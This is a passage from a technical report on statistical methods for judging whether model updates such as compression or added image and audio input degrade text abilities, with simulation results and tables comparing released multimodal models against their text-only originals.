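The coin-toss argument assumes that each flip is independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or by translating one question into ten languages. If the new version misreads a passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong. In the extreme case, where the ten questions on each passage always flip together, 1,000 questions provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the true standard error is about three times the calculated one.

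Mandujano Reyes describes a correction that Evan Miller proposed in 2024. Applied to two versions, it starts from the same scores of −1, 0 and +1:

1. Subtract the average score from each question's score.
2. Add up the results within each group of related questions.
3. Square each group's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

If flips within a group tend to go the same way, the group totals are large and the standard error rises. If the questions are unrelated, the standard error is close to the ordinary one. Another method, which Chandrahas includes in a free software library, is to redraw whole groups at random many times and see how much the average change varies.

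In simulations of a single model's average score, Mandujano Reyes found that the corrected standard error was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one, depending on how large the groups were and how strongly their questions were related. A factor of 1.4 would change the conclusion in the mathematics example, because the standard error would rise from 1.0 point to 1.4 and the p-value from about 0.03 to about 0.08.

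### How many questions a claim of safety needs

If McNemar's test finds no loss, the benchmark may have been too small to detect one. To claim that the new version is not meaningfully worse at mathematics, the developer needs a non-inferiority test and has to fix the margin, the largest acceptable loss, in advance.

Let *D* be the measured change, negative for a loss, and let *m* be the margin. The test passes if

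*D* − *z*_α × √(*f*/*n*) ≥ −*m*

For a one-sided test at 5%, *z*_α is 1.645. The left-hand side is a pessimistic estimate of the change, and it must still be within the margin.

The test also needs enough power. If the true change is zero, the measured change will be above −*z*_β × √(*f*/*n*) in 80% of evaluations, where *z*_β is 0.84. A result exactly at that limit still passes if (*z*_α + *z*_β) × √(*f*/*n*) is no larger than *m*. Solving for the number of questions gives

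*n* = *f*(*z*_α + *z*_β)² / *m*²

With a flip rate of 10% and a margin of two points, *n* is 0.10 × 6.18/0.0004, or about 1,550. Halving the margin to one point quadruples *n* to about 6,200. The 1,000 questions in the mathematics example would be enough for a margin of about 2.5 points.

Singh applied this formula to the flip rates that compressed models show on common benchmarks. For a two-point margin, MMLU typically needs 2,164 questions, while GPQA, the benchmark of hard science questions, needs only 749. Difficulty doesn't enter the formula. GPQA needs fewer questions because compressed models typically flip on 4.8% of them, compared with 14% on MMLU. Even at that low flip rate, the 198-question version of GPQA is too small to test a margin below about 3.9 points with 80% power.

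Adding image input may cause more flips than compression does, particularly if the developer retrains the language model's weights. Singh warns against applying these figures to other kinds of change, so the developer should first measure the flip rate by running both versions on a small sample of questions.

The formula also assumes that the true change is exactly zero. If the update lowers the true score by one point and the margin is two, only one point separates the true change from the margin, so the test needs four times as many questions. Singh presents the formula as the sample size for an equivalence test, which must rule out large gains as well as large losses. For that stricter test, this number of questions gives about 60% power. The 80% figure is correct for a non-inferiority test, which is enough when the developer is worried only about losses.

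Published evaluations often don't meet these requirements. Among 309 comparisons that Singh took from one vendor's recent compressed models, 17% had enough evidence to show that accuracy stayed within two points, 6% showed a significant difference, and the remaining 78% showed neither. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original, and found none with a margin set in advance.

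### Three rules for releasing a model

A developer can turn the same measurements into a release decision in several ways. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three. With *s* for the standard error, they are:

- Point estimate: release the model if the measured loss is within the margin, *D* ≥ −*m*.
- No harm detected: release it unless the data show a loss beyond the margin, so it passes if *D* + 1.645*s* ≥ −*m*.
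- Non-inferiority: release it only if the data rule out such a loss, *D* − 1.645*s* ≥ −*m*.

The second and third rules differ by one sign, so noisy data makes the second easier to pass and the third harder. In the mathematics example, with a margin of three points, the measured loss is two points and the standard error is one. The model passes the first two rules but fails the third, the non-inferiority test, because the true loss could plausibly be as large as 3.6 points.

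Suppose the developer had asked only 100 questions. The standard error would be about 3.2 points. Under "no harm detected", the new version would pass with any measured loss up to 8.2 points. To pass the non-inferiority test, it would have to score at least 2.2 points higher than the old version. A developer who uses "no harm detected" can therefore make release easier by testing less.

With a large enough benchmark, a model can also have a statistically significant loss and still pass the non-inferiority test. If the margin in the example were four points, the new version would pass even though McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03. The loss is probably real, but the developer would have decided in advance that a loss of that size was acceptable.

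### What happens with many abilities

In another compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, Kübler and colleagues found a loss that an overall test missed. When they pooled all the questions from the six benchmarks, the p-value for a loss was 0.21. They then took the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and simulated how strong the strongest of six would look by chance, which gave a p-value of 0.014. Pooling works well when an update does a little damage everywhere, but an off-target change may affect only one ability.

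A developer could instead test each ability separately and apply one of the three release rules to all of them. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 1, 8 and 32 abilities, 512 test items for each ability, and a margin of two points. In the harmful model, one ability had truly fallen by 2.2 points and the others had risen by eight. In the safe model, every ability had risen by one point. The "no harm detected" rule included a Bonferroni correction for the number of abilities, but the non-inferiority rule did not. Each figure below comes from 20,000 simulated evaluations.

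| Abilities tested | Harmful model released under "no harm detected" | Harmful model released under non-inferiority | Safe model released under non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 2.9% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 2.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 2.6% | 23.9% |

The point-estimate rule released the harmful model about 41% of the time, however many abilities there were.

The 99.7% is close to a worst case, because the harmed ability had fallen only 0.2 points beyond the margin, and a test with 512 items can't reliably detect so small an excess. The "no harm detected" rule would catch a larger loss more often, but with 32 abilities it would still allow a model's release half the time if one ability had fallen by about 4.6 points, more than twice the margin.

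The correction itself is part of the problem, because it requires stronger evidence before the evaluator declares a loss. In this simulation, the threshold for flagging a measured loss rises from about 3.4 points with one ability to about 4.6 points with 32 abilities and the correction. The correction prevents false alarms but makes real harm easier to miss, as it could have done with the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial.

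The non-inferiority rule needs no correction when the developer releases a model only if every ability passes. The argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose the model is harmful. Then at least one ability, for example refusing dangerous requests, has fallen by more than its margin.
2. The developer releases the model only if it passes all the tests, so it must pass the refusal test.
3. When the true loss is beyond the margin, the refusal test passes at most 5% of the time.
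4. The probability of releasing the harmful model is therefore at most 5%, whatever happens on the other tests.

The number of abilities doesn't matter, nor does whether their results are correlated, because extra tests can only give the harmful model more chances to fail.

Claims of improvement, by contrast, need a correction such as Holm's. If the developer announces whichever of the 32 abilities improved, one lucky result is enough to make the announcement false. The FDA's burn and migraine examples differ in the same way.

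Requiring every ability to pass reduces power, as in the earlier example of ten release tests. In the table, the safe model passed 96% of the time with one ability but only 24% with 32. With an unnecessary Bonferroni correction, the safe model was almost never released. More data solves the problem. With 2,048 items per ability, the safe model passed essentially every time. Correlation between abilities also helps, because chance failures then tend to occur together rather than separately.

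Low power affects safety as well as convenience, because rejecting safe models raises the share of released models that are harmful. The 5% limit applies to the chance that each harmful model passes, and doesn't mean that 95% of released models are safe. Suppose a developer tests 50 models like the harmful one and 50 like the safe one, with 32 abilities and 512 items each. The non-inferiority rule would release about one harmful model and twelve safe ones, so nearly a tenth of the released models would be harmful.

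Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the old version whenever a new one fails. They tried this on small networks that read handwritten digits, treating each of the ten digits as a separate ability and using a margin of three points. Every proposed update failed, because there were only 35 to 37 test images per digit and the test made worst-case assumptions about how much scores could vary. The procedure avoided harm but was no use to a developer who wanted to ship an improvement.

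### Choosing the best of many candidates

These guarantees apply to one model that the developer chose before the test. In practice, developers train many candidates with different data mixtures and settings, score them all and keep the best. The best score is usually too high, because it tends to reflect good luck as well as quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If twenty candidates are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of one point, the top scorer will on average appear about 1.9 points better than it is.

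The same problem undermines a safety test. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, each with slightly more than the permitted loss, and released any that passed a non-inferiority test at 5%. They released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates reduced that rate to 3.0%. This correction is needed because only one candidate has to pass for a harmful model to be released. Testing more abilities requires no correction, since a candidate must pass on all of them.

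The simplest solution is to choose a candidate on one set of questions and test it once on another. If it fails and the developer retrains it, the developer needs either new questions for the retrained model or a plan for repeated testing made in advance, because otherwise each repair is another attempt at the same test.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often updates fail to improve a model when developers skip this separation. The models were small classifiers for data in tables, such as patient records, and each could be updated in at least 173 ways in the main two-class tasks. The usual practice was to pick the update that did best on validation data and accept it if it beat the current model on the same data. Sunaryono then checked each accepted update on separate data not used to choose it. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates brought no improvement.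 When the apparent gain was at most half a point, 38% to 64% of accepted updates failed to improve the model, compared with at most 4% when the gain was above two points.

BRIDGE is a method for using limited data to both choose and judge an update:

1. Divide the data into three parts.
2. Choose the best update on two parts, and compare it with the current model on the third.
3. Repeat until each part has served once as the judge, then pool the three sets of comparisons.
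4. Resample the pooled results 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies.
5. Accept the update only if the gain exceeds half a point in about 95% of the resamples.

This reduced the share of false improvements to between 0% and 1.7%. Simpler rules that also kept choosing and judging separate, such as setting aside a test set, gave rates between 0% and 3.0%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the separation. These results are for tabular classifiers and don't give a rate for language models, but picking the highest of several noisy scores causes the same bias with any kind of model.

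The direction of the bias depends on which version the developer selected. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) studied a case where the developer had selected the old version. The developer picks the best of three models on 256 questions, trains it further, and asks whether the update is better. The old model's score on those questions is inflated because the model was chosen for scoring highest on them. Reusing the questions to compare the two versions therefore tends to make the update look worse than it is, by 1.1 to 1.75 points on average in their main experiments.

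Reusing the questions also saves money, because the old model has already answered them. Collecting 256 new answers gives 256 paired comparisons, but only 128 if the questions are new, since both models must answer each one. Chen and Li proved that McNemar's test still accepts a non-improving update at most 5% of the time if the questions are independent, the developer chose the highest scorer, and the plan for each model's further training didn't depend on the selection results.

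They tested this by training open models in ways meant to help or harm them. When the models sorted customers' banking questions by topic, the test with reused questions accepted 22 of 24 helpful updates, and the test with fresh questions accepted 21. Neither accepted any of the 24 harmful updates. On a grammar task, the test with reused questions accepted 26 of 32 helpful updates, and the test with fresh questions accepted 28. Neither test was clearly more accurate in these main experiments. In an older set of 112 updates that had all helped, the test with reused questions did better, accepting 88% compared with 77% for the test with fresh questions.

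A developer adding images usually selects among new versions, so the protective effect doesn't apply. If the developer chose the released version partly for its text scores, those scores will understate the damage to text. If the developer looked only at image scores, there is less reason to expect bias in the text results, though the image scores will probably exaggerate the image gain. A release report should therefore state which benchmarks the developer used to choose the final version.

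### Small losses that accumulate

Even a perfect non-inferiority test permits small losses. If each update is allowed to lower the score by one point and each new version is compared only with the one before it, ten updates could lower the score by ten points without any of them failing the test.

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly worse treatment can become the standard for the next round of trials, which drug researchers call bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing the non-inferiority margin at least partly on the comparison drug's original placebo-controlled trials, rather than only on how it performed in a later trial against another drug.

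Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated updates to diagnostic software. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could lose up to five points on one measure if it improved on the other. In their first simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. Each update was acceptable by itself, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures ended significantly below their starting values.

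The basic remedy is to keep one fixed reference version and require every later version to stay within the margin relative to it. The total permitted loss is then the same after ten updates as after one. But Feng and colleagues found a weakness in this approach in a second simulation. The proposed models improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The rule that compared each proposal only with the first version did worst. Once the software had become much better than the first version, an update could lose most of that progress and still pass.

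Feng and colleagues dealt with both problems by testing each update against every version they had previously approved. This prevented the steady decline in the first simulation and kept performance much more stable in the second. However, comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance in the second simulation, because its looser tests approved good updates more readily. An update has to pass every comparison, so the tests need no correction for the number of earlier versions, for the same reason that they need none for the number of abilities.

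Testing more updates gives a developer more chances to approve a harmful one. If each test has up to a 5% chance of approving a harmful update, a developer who tests twenty harmful updates can expect to release up to one of them. Feng and colleagues therefore limited the total error allowance over a moving window of fifteen rounds, so that the expected number of bad approvals in a window was at most 0.2.

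The natural fixed reference for a model that has gained image input is the last text-only version. The developer needs to keep either that model or its answers to the test questions. Later versions will probably disagree with it on more questions as training continues, which increases the number of test questions needed. If the flip rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the sample-size formula gives twice as many questions for the same margin.

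## Released multimodal models compared with the text models they came from

The most direct way to look for off-target changes is to give the same text-only questions to a model that reads images and to the text model it came from. Developers of open models often publish both versions, so outsiders can make this comparison without training anything. The results describe models that people use, but the new modality is only one of several possible reasons for a difference in scores.

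### The first reports of forgetting

In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, an early study of forgetting in these models, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked four image-reading models to name the object or digit in a picture, and compared each model with the image encoder inside it. They didn't test text. Most of the models did worse than their own encoders, so they had failed to keep a visual skill. Some of the failures also concerned the form of the answer. For a picture labelled "aquarium fish", one model replied "a picture of a fish in a tank", which Zhai and colleagues class as a hallucination.

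In *WINGS*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) did test performance on text, and called the problem "text-only forgetting". They trained two text models, Qwen1.5 and Vicuna, on the same image data and ran 16 text benchmarks. Qwen1.5 lost accuracy on 12 of them and gained on four. Its largest loss was 13.3 points, on a school reading-comprehension exam, and its largest gain was 6.1 points, on questions about social situations. The same image data can harm one text model much more than another. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, Qwen1.5 fell from 60.9% to 51.2%, while Vicuna fell by only about half a point.

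### Six pairs of models

Zhu and colleagues compared six multimodal models with their text-only originals. Three came from Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion weights. The others came from the much larger Qwen2-72B, the older Qwen-7B, and Vicuna. The new training ranged from 520,000 audio examples for Qwen2-Audio to more than 1.4 trillion tokens for the two Qwen2-VL models.

The tests covered six kinds of text ability. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro measure knowledge. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. The long-document tests required the model to find a hidden passkey or answer questions from ZeroScrolls. GPQA, MATH and HumanEval+ test reasoning in science, mathematics and programming. MMMLU is MMLU in other languages. HarmBench measures the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carries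 out.

Each cell gives the text model's score, then the multimodal model's, in percent. The three HumanEval+ rows give the share of problems a model solves within one, five and ten attempts.

| Test (questions) | Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B (image, video) | Qwen2-7B, LLaVA-Video (video) | Qwen2-7B, LLaVA-OneVision (image) | Qwen-7B, Qwen2-Audio (audio) | Vicuna-7B, LLaVA-1.5 (image) | Qwen2-72B, Qwen2-VL-72B (image, video) |
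|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (14,079) | 66.2 → 66.5 | 66.2 → 66.6 | 66.2 → 65.4 | 38.4 → 41.9 | 45.5 → 48.9 | 79.0 → 81.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (12,032) | 35.1 → 40.0 | 35.1 → 37.7 | 35.1 → 37.9 | 14.9 → 12.1 | 17.8 → 20.9 | 48.7 → 50.2 |
| IFEval (541) | 58.2 → 48.6 | 58.2 → 48.8 | 58.2 → 28.6 | 25.7 → 19.4 | 41.8 → 37.6 | 81.4 → 62.9 |
| Passkey (400) | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 35.5 → 30.5 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 100 → 100 |
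| ZeroScrolls (21) | 85.7 → 90.5 | 85.7 → 76.2 | 85.7 → 76.2 | 0.0 → 14.3 | 0.0 → 9.5 | 85.7 → 90.5 |
| GPQA (198) | 13.6 → 10.6 | 13.6 → 8.6 | 13.6 → 4.6 | 5.1 → 4.6 | 10.1 → 8.6 | 10.1 → 9.6 |
| MATH (5,000) | 60.0 → 49.8 | 60.0 → 47.2 | 60.0 → 14.6 | 8.6 → 2.2 | 6.1 → 19.6 | 70.0 → 64.7 |
| HumanEval+, 1 attempt (164) | 54.2 → 37.6 | 54.2 → 41.8 | 54.2 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 8.0 → 6.8 | 72.5 → 47.7 |
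| HumanEval+, 5 attempts | 82.8 → 75.4 | 82.8 → 80.2 | 82.8 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 24.3 → 22.6 | 88.1 → 88.0 |
| HumanEval+, 10 attempts | 93.4 → 92.1 | 93.4 → 92.1 | 93.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 43.9 → 42.0 | 93.4 → 96.7 |
| MMMLU (196,588) | 51.4 → 51.4 | 51.4 → 48.9 | 51.4 → 48.2 | 33.9 → 30.0 | 30.1 → 35.3 | 67.0 → 68.7 |
| HarmBench attack success, lower is safer (200) | 15.9 → 11.4 | 15.9 → 36.0 | 15.9 → 34.1 | 8.2 → 0.0 | 24.6 → 44.4 | 1.5 → 11.2 |

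The multimodal models did worse than the text models they came from in 43 of the 72 comparisons, better in 20 and the same in nine. Zhu and colleagues conclude that images and video add knowledge, but that adding a modality harms instruction following, reasoning and safety, and has mixed effects on other languages.

### Which changes could be luck

The table has no margins of error. The following estimates for the first pair, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, are this report's own calculations from the paper's published scores and test sizes.

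A z-value is a change divided by its standard error. On MATH, the standard error is

√(0.600 × 0.400/5,000 + 0.498 × 0.502/5,000) ≈ 0.99 points

so the loss of 10.2 points has a z-value of 10.3. Without any correction, a z-value of about 2 is enough for significance at the 5% level.

| Test | Change in score | z-value | p-value | Survives Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | −10.2 | 10.3 | below 0.0001 | yes |
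| MMLU-Pro | +4.9 | 7.9 | below 0.0001 | yes |
| IFEval | −9.6 | 3.2 | 0.001 | yes |
| HumanEval+, 1 attempt | −16.6 | 3.1 | 0.002 | yes |
| HarmBench attack success | −4.5 (safer) | 1.3 | 0.19 | no |
| GPQA | −3.0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | no |
| MMLU | +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.59 | no |

So the gain on MMLU-Pro and the losses in mathematics, instruction following and coding are probably real. They would all remain significant if the family also included the three remaining benchmarks, two of which were ties. If it included all 72 comparisons, only the MATH and MMLU-Pro results would remain significant.

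These figures are rough because the calculation treats the IFEval score as a single yes-or-no result per prompt, although the score is an average of four ways of marking the same 541 prompts. The calculation also treats the two models' answers as independent, because the paper gives only totals.

There is much less evidence that video training helps with long documents. Both Qwen2-VL models rose from 85.7% to 90.5% on ZeroScrolls, but the test has only 21 questions, so each model gained one correct answer, going from 18 to 19. LLaVA-Video, which was trained on video, fell from 18 to 16, and so did LLaVA-OneVision, which was trained only on single images. The passkey test could not show a gain for these models because Qwen2 already scored 100%.

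With results for each question, we could use paired tests, which suit comparisons between two versions of one model. These tests could change some of the conclusions. On GPQA, Qwen2-7B got 27 questions right and Qwen2-VL-7B got 21. If the newer model got six of those 27 wrong and no others right, a two-sided paired test gives a p-value of 0.03. If it got 16 of them wrong and 10 others right, the net loss is still six, but the p-value is about 0.33. The published percentages are consistent with both cases. Results for each question would also show whether the MATH loss is concentrated in one topic, such as geometry, or spread over all of them.

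Failing to detect a change doesn't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for GPQA runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 3, and the attack success rate may have changed by anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 2. Only the MMLU result comes close to supporting a claim of no harm. Its interval runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.4, so a developer who had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of up to one point could have said that MMLU accuracy was not meaningfully worse.

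Multimodal training may change how a model processes text even if its scores stay the same. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal activations for text and for images, took the direction that separates the two averages, and removed it while the model answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, this lowered accuracy at following directions described in words by 27.2 points. In LLaMA-7B, the text model they paired with it, accuracy fell by only 2.0 points. Chameleon had come to depend on image-related structure for a task with no image in it. This doesn't make its answers better or worse, but a model that reaches its answers differently may fail on different questions, including ones that no benchmark contains.

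### Checking the general statements against the table

With 72 tests at the 5% level, an evaluator should expect three or four false findings (72 × 0.05 = 3.6) even if none of the models had changed. The same rough method gives about 37 significant differences (25 losses and 12 gains), and about 29 of them survive a Bonferroni correction for all 72 tests. That is far more than chance would produce, though one or two of the weaker differences may well be false.

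The 72 results are also not independent. Three pairs share the scores of Qwen2-7B, so if that model scored high on IFEval by chance, all three models built from it would appear to have gotten worse. The three HumanEval+ rows overlap too, because they measure the same skill on the same 164 problems.

The claim about instruction following has the best support. IFEval scores fell in all six pairs, and only the drop for LLaVA-1.5 was small enough to be due to chance. The other claims have exceptions, some of them large.

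Zhu and colleagues write that reasoning declined in every tested domain, but LLaVA-1.5 scored 19.6% on MATH, compared with 6.1% for Vicuna, the text model it was built from. This is one of the clearest changes in the table. Vicuna was weak at mathematics, so almost any further training on worked questions might have helped it.

The paper names Qwen2-VL-7B as the only model whose attack success rate did not rise, but Qwen2-Audio's fell from 8.2% to 0.0%. This drop may not mean that Qwen2-Audio learned to refuse, and attack success rates are hard to interpret without reading the replies. Qwen2-Audio also scored 2.2% on MATH and solved no programming problems, and a model that can't give a usable answer to a harmless request probably can't give one to a harmful request either.

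They also suggest that larger models lose less reasoning ability because spare weights absorb the new training, but with only one pair at the larger size, the evidence doesn't support a general rule in either direction. The 72-billion-weight model lost about half as much as the 7-billion-weight one on MATH, but it lost more on HumanEval+ with one attempt (24.8 points against 16.6) and on IFEval (18.5 against 9.6). Its attack success rate also rose by nearly ten points, while the smaller model's fell.

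The claim that knowledge grows with the amount of visual training is weaker still. It rests on a comparison of two models. Qwen2-VL-7B gained about five points on MMLU-Pro, and LLaVA-Video, which had far less data, gained about half that. But LLaVA-1.5 had the least visual training and gained 3.1 points, more than LLaVA-Video, while Qwen2-VL-72B had as much as any model and gained only 1.5. For audio, the paper reports an average knowledge gain of 0.4 points, which combines a rise of 3.5 on MMLU with a fall of 2.8 on MMLU-Pro, both too large to be due to chance.

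### Scores of zero

LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.0 on HumanEval+, even with ten attempts at each of the 164 problems. Qwen2-7B, the text model it was built from, solved 93.4% of them within ten attempts. Taken literally, the score means that training on a few million images completely removed the model's ability to program. Or the model may still have written programs, but in a form that the automatic scorer could not read or run, perhaps because it surrounded them with ordinary sentences or stopped too early.

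Two results suggest that the scorer caused the 0.0. Qwen-7B, a text model, also scored 0.0, so images can't be the reason. In the WINGS paper, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen-VL, an image-reading relative of Qwen-7B, scored 34.6% on a different set of short Python problems, so models of that family could write working code.

The GPQA column has a similar problem. Its questions offer four choices, so guessing would score about 25%, yet the column's best score is 13.6% and LLaVA-OneVision's is 4.6%. Lost scientific knowledge alone can't explain scores this far below chance. Many replies must have failed for some other reason, most likely because the scorer found no clear choice in them.

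Zhu and colleagues also merged several models by averaging their weights. An average of Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision solved 47.8% of the programming problems at the first attempt, slightly more than the 46.0% for an average of the first two alone. This is weaker evidence, because the other two models could have supplied the skill. But if LLaVA-OneVision's weights no longer supported programming at all, including them would probably have lowered the score.

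This evidence doesn't settle why the model scored zero, but reading twenty of the failed replies would. If they contain working programs, the model mainly failed to follow the expected format. That failure still matters to anyone whose software reads the model's output, though not to a person reading it on a screen, and a developer would fix it differently from a loss of programming ability. The fall on MATH from 60.0% to 14.6% may have the same cause, so it shouldn't count as a 45-point loss of mathematical ability until someone has checked.

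The merging results also suggest that some of the other damage is easy to reverse. The average of Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-Video scored 54.8% on IFEval and 52.9% on MATH, higher than either model alone, even without the original Qwen2-7B in the mix. Part of each model's loss seems to come from shifts specific to its own training, which partly cancel when the models are averaged. When Zhu and colleagues added the original Qwen2-7B and weighted the models, IFEval recovered to 58.1% and MATH to 57.0%, but the score on a video benchmark fell by about two points.

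### What else changed along with the modality

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of every change between the two releases. The multimodal model was trained on images and on new text, often in a different style, and has usually had its own final tuning for conversation and safety. Any of these can raise or lower a text score. Sometimes it is also unclear which text model the multimodal model came from. The tables by Zhu and colleagues list Qwen-7B as the text model behind Qwen2-Audio, while their discussion names Qwen2-7B-Chat.

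*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports one model's text scores throughout its training, which shows how much the later stages matter. NVIDIA started from a text model with 12 billion parameters, trained it on images and other data, and then added stages to recover the text ability it had lost. The scores include LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, and RULER, which tests the use of long documents.

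| Test | Original text model | After the first image stage | After the code repair stage | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 70.0 | 50.9 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| RULER | 77.9 | 8.8 | 21.5 | 72.1 |
| IFEval (strict, by prompt) | 84.2 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 78.2 |
| GPQA | 65.0 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) | 77.8 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 |

Testing the model after the first stage would have shown a collapse in its use of long documents, whereas testing only the final model would have shown a loss of about six points. Both results would be correct for the model tested, but neither would show how images affect language models in general.

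The developers first tried mixing more programming examples into the image stage, which didn't work. They then added a stage of only programming problems, which restored the LiveCodeBench score, and a stage of very long inputs, which restored most of the RULER score. They could target these two losses because they had measured them. They added no stage for instruction following, which stayed six points down. An ability that nobody tested could have dropped as much as the RULER score did and not recovered.

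Experiments with text-only controls suggest that the new training text causes much of the harm. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained two Llama models on several sets of examples, some with images and some with text alone. Instruction following fell in nearly every case, including three of the four models trained without images. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) likewise attributes much of a loss in grammar in very small models to the switch from ordinary text to captions. If the same is true of the released pairs, a developer could avoid some of the damage by choosing better text while keeping all the images.

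Confounding can also hide harm. If adding images weakens a model's mathematics but the developer also adds better mathematics training data, the multimodal model may score the same as the original text model. Separating the two effects requires matched training runs that differ only in the images, as Qwen3-Omni's developers attempted.

This kind of comparison is useful to a customer deciding whether to replace the old model with the new one, because the cause of any differences hardly matters to that decision. It is a poor guide for a developer who wants to predict how adding the next modality will affect a model, or to work out which part of the training to change.

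### Newer models

Newer multimodal models still tend to score lower on reasoning than the text models they came from, though usually by a smaller margin than older multimodal models did. The gain in knowledge seen in the older models has not recurred.

The reversal on knowledge appears even within the work of Zhu and colleagues, who separately compared Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also handles images, video and audio. The MMLU-Pro score fell from 56.3% to 47.0%, far more than chance would produce on 12,032 questions. Scores also fell by 4.0 points on MATH, 5.6 on GPQA and 6.1 on programming.

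The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares its larger model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct on 14 text benchmarks. The Omni model scored lower on 12, equal on one and higher on one, with an average loss of about 1.4 points. The largest loss was five points, on questions about long documents. The Omni model lost between 0.1 and 1.0 points on each of the four knowledge tests. On the two instruction-following tests, it tied on one and scored 1.5 points higher on the other. The developers credit that gain to training done after the new modalities were added, including rewards for good behaviour in long conversations.

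They call the two models "on par" in text, but scores fell on 12 of the 13 benchmarks that changed. Most of the individual losses are small enough to be noise. However, if each benchmark were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 12 or more of the 13 would fall less than 0.2% of the time. The benchmarks overlap, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, but a small general loss is still a better description than no loss. A customer might reasonably accept that loss in exchange for speech.

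The report also calls Plus-Instruct the Omni model's "text-only counterpart", but its own tables include Plus-Instruct's scores on image benchmarks, so the comparison mainly concerns the addition of audio. The Omni model also had its own final tuning, so Plus-Instruct is not simply an earlier version of it. Adding audio can harm a model. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) identifies the forgetting of text abilities as one of two reasons why speech-adapted models fall short of the original text models.

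Other recent pairs, such as GLM-5V-Turbo and its text predecessor, also show modest changes. In *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), the image-reading versions of models that turn documents into lists of numbers for search did slightly worse on text than text-only models of similar size. Researchers still find large losses when they use standard image training without repair stages. In *NeuPAT* (2026), which proposes a gentler method, standard training lowered the average of 11 language benchmarks from 49.0 to 43.9, with drops of more than ten points on three of them. It also lowered text scores in each of the five other text models tested. The smaller losses in recent commercial models are therefore probably due more to careful training than to newer text models being naturally resistant to such losses.

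The best evidence for a gain comes from long texts, which ZeroScrolls had tested with only 21 questions, too few to show anything. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) gave models long lists of invented facts, such as who lives in which city and who likes which food, and asked questions that required looking up one or two of them. Across three generations of Qwen models, the image-reading versions did better than the text versions, and the gap grew as the lists got longer. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B answered 62.6% of questions correctly and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0%.

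These pairs have the same confounders as the others, so Buzeta and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch. It first learned a similar lookup task from text with at most eight objects, and got 37.2% right on longer lists. After further training on pictures of the objects, and then on a mixture of pictures and text, it got 69.5% right on the longer text lists. Their explanation is that the text model had learned to find facts by counting positions, which fails on longer lists. Objects can appear anywhere in a picture, so the model had to match them by what they were. Training on text with meaningless filler between the facts raised accuracy to 57.5%, so practice with longer inputs explains only part of the improvement.

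This benefit doesn't extend to every task where one might expect it. In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave models computer code that draws rectangles and trapeziums, one line at a time and in shuffled order, and asked how many of each shape there were. The task is easy for someone who can picture the result. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did well when they saw the finished drawing, but given only the code, they did about as badly as Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo, the text models they came from. The researchers then trained a copy of the image-reading model to produce, from the code alone, the internal numbers it would have had with the drawing in view. This training never included the counting task, but it substantially improved the model's counts from code, a gain that ordinary training had not produced.

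## Controlled training experiments on added modalities and tool use

Comparisons of released models can't separate the effect of a new modality from the effects of other changes in training. In a controlled experiment, researchers train two models identically except for one factor, so any difference between the models that is too large to be due to chance should come from that factor.

### Three matched Qwen models

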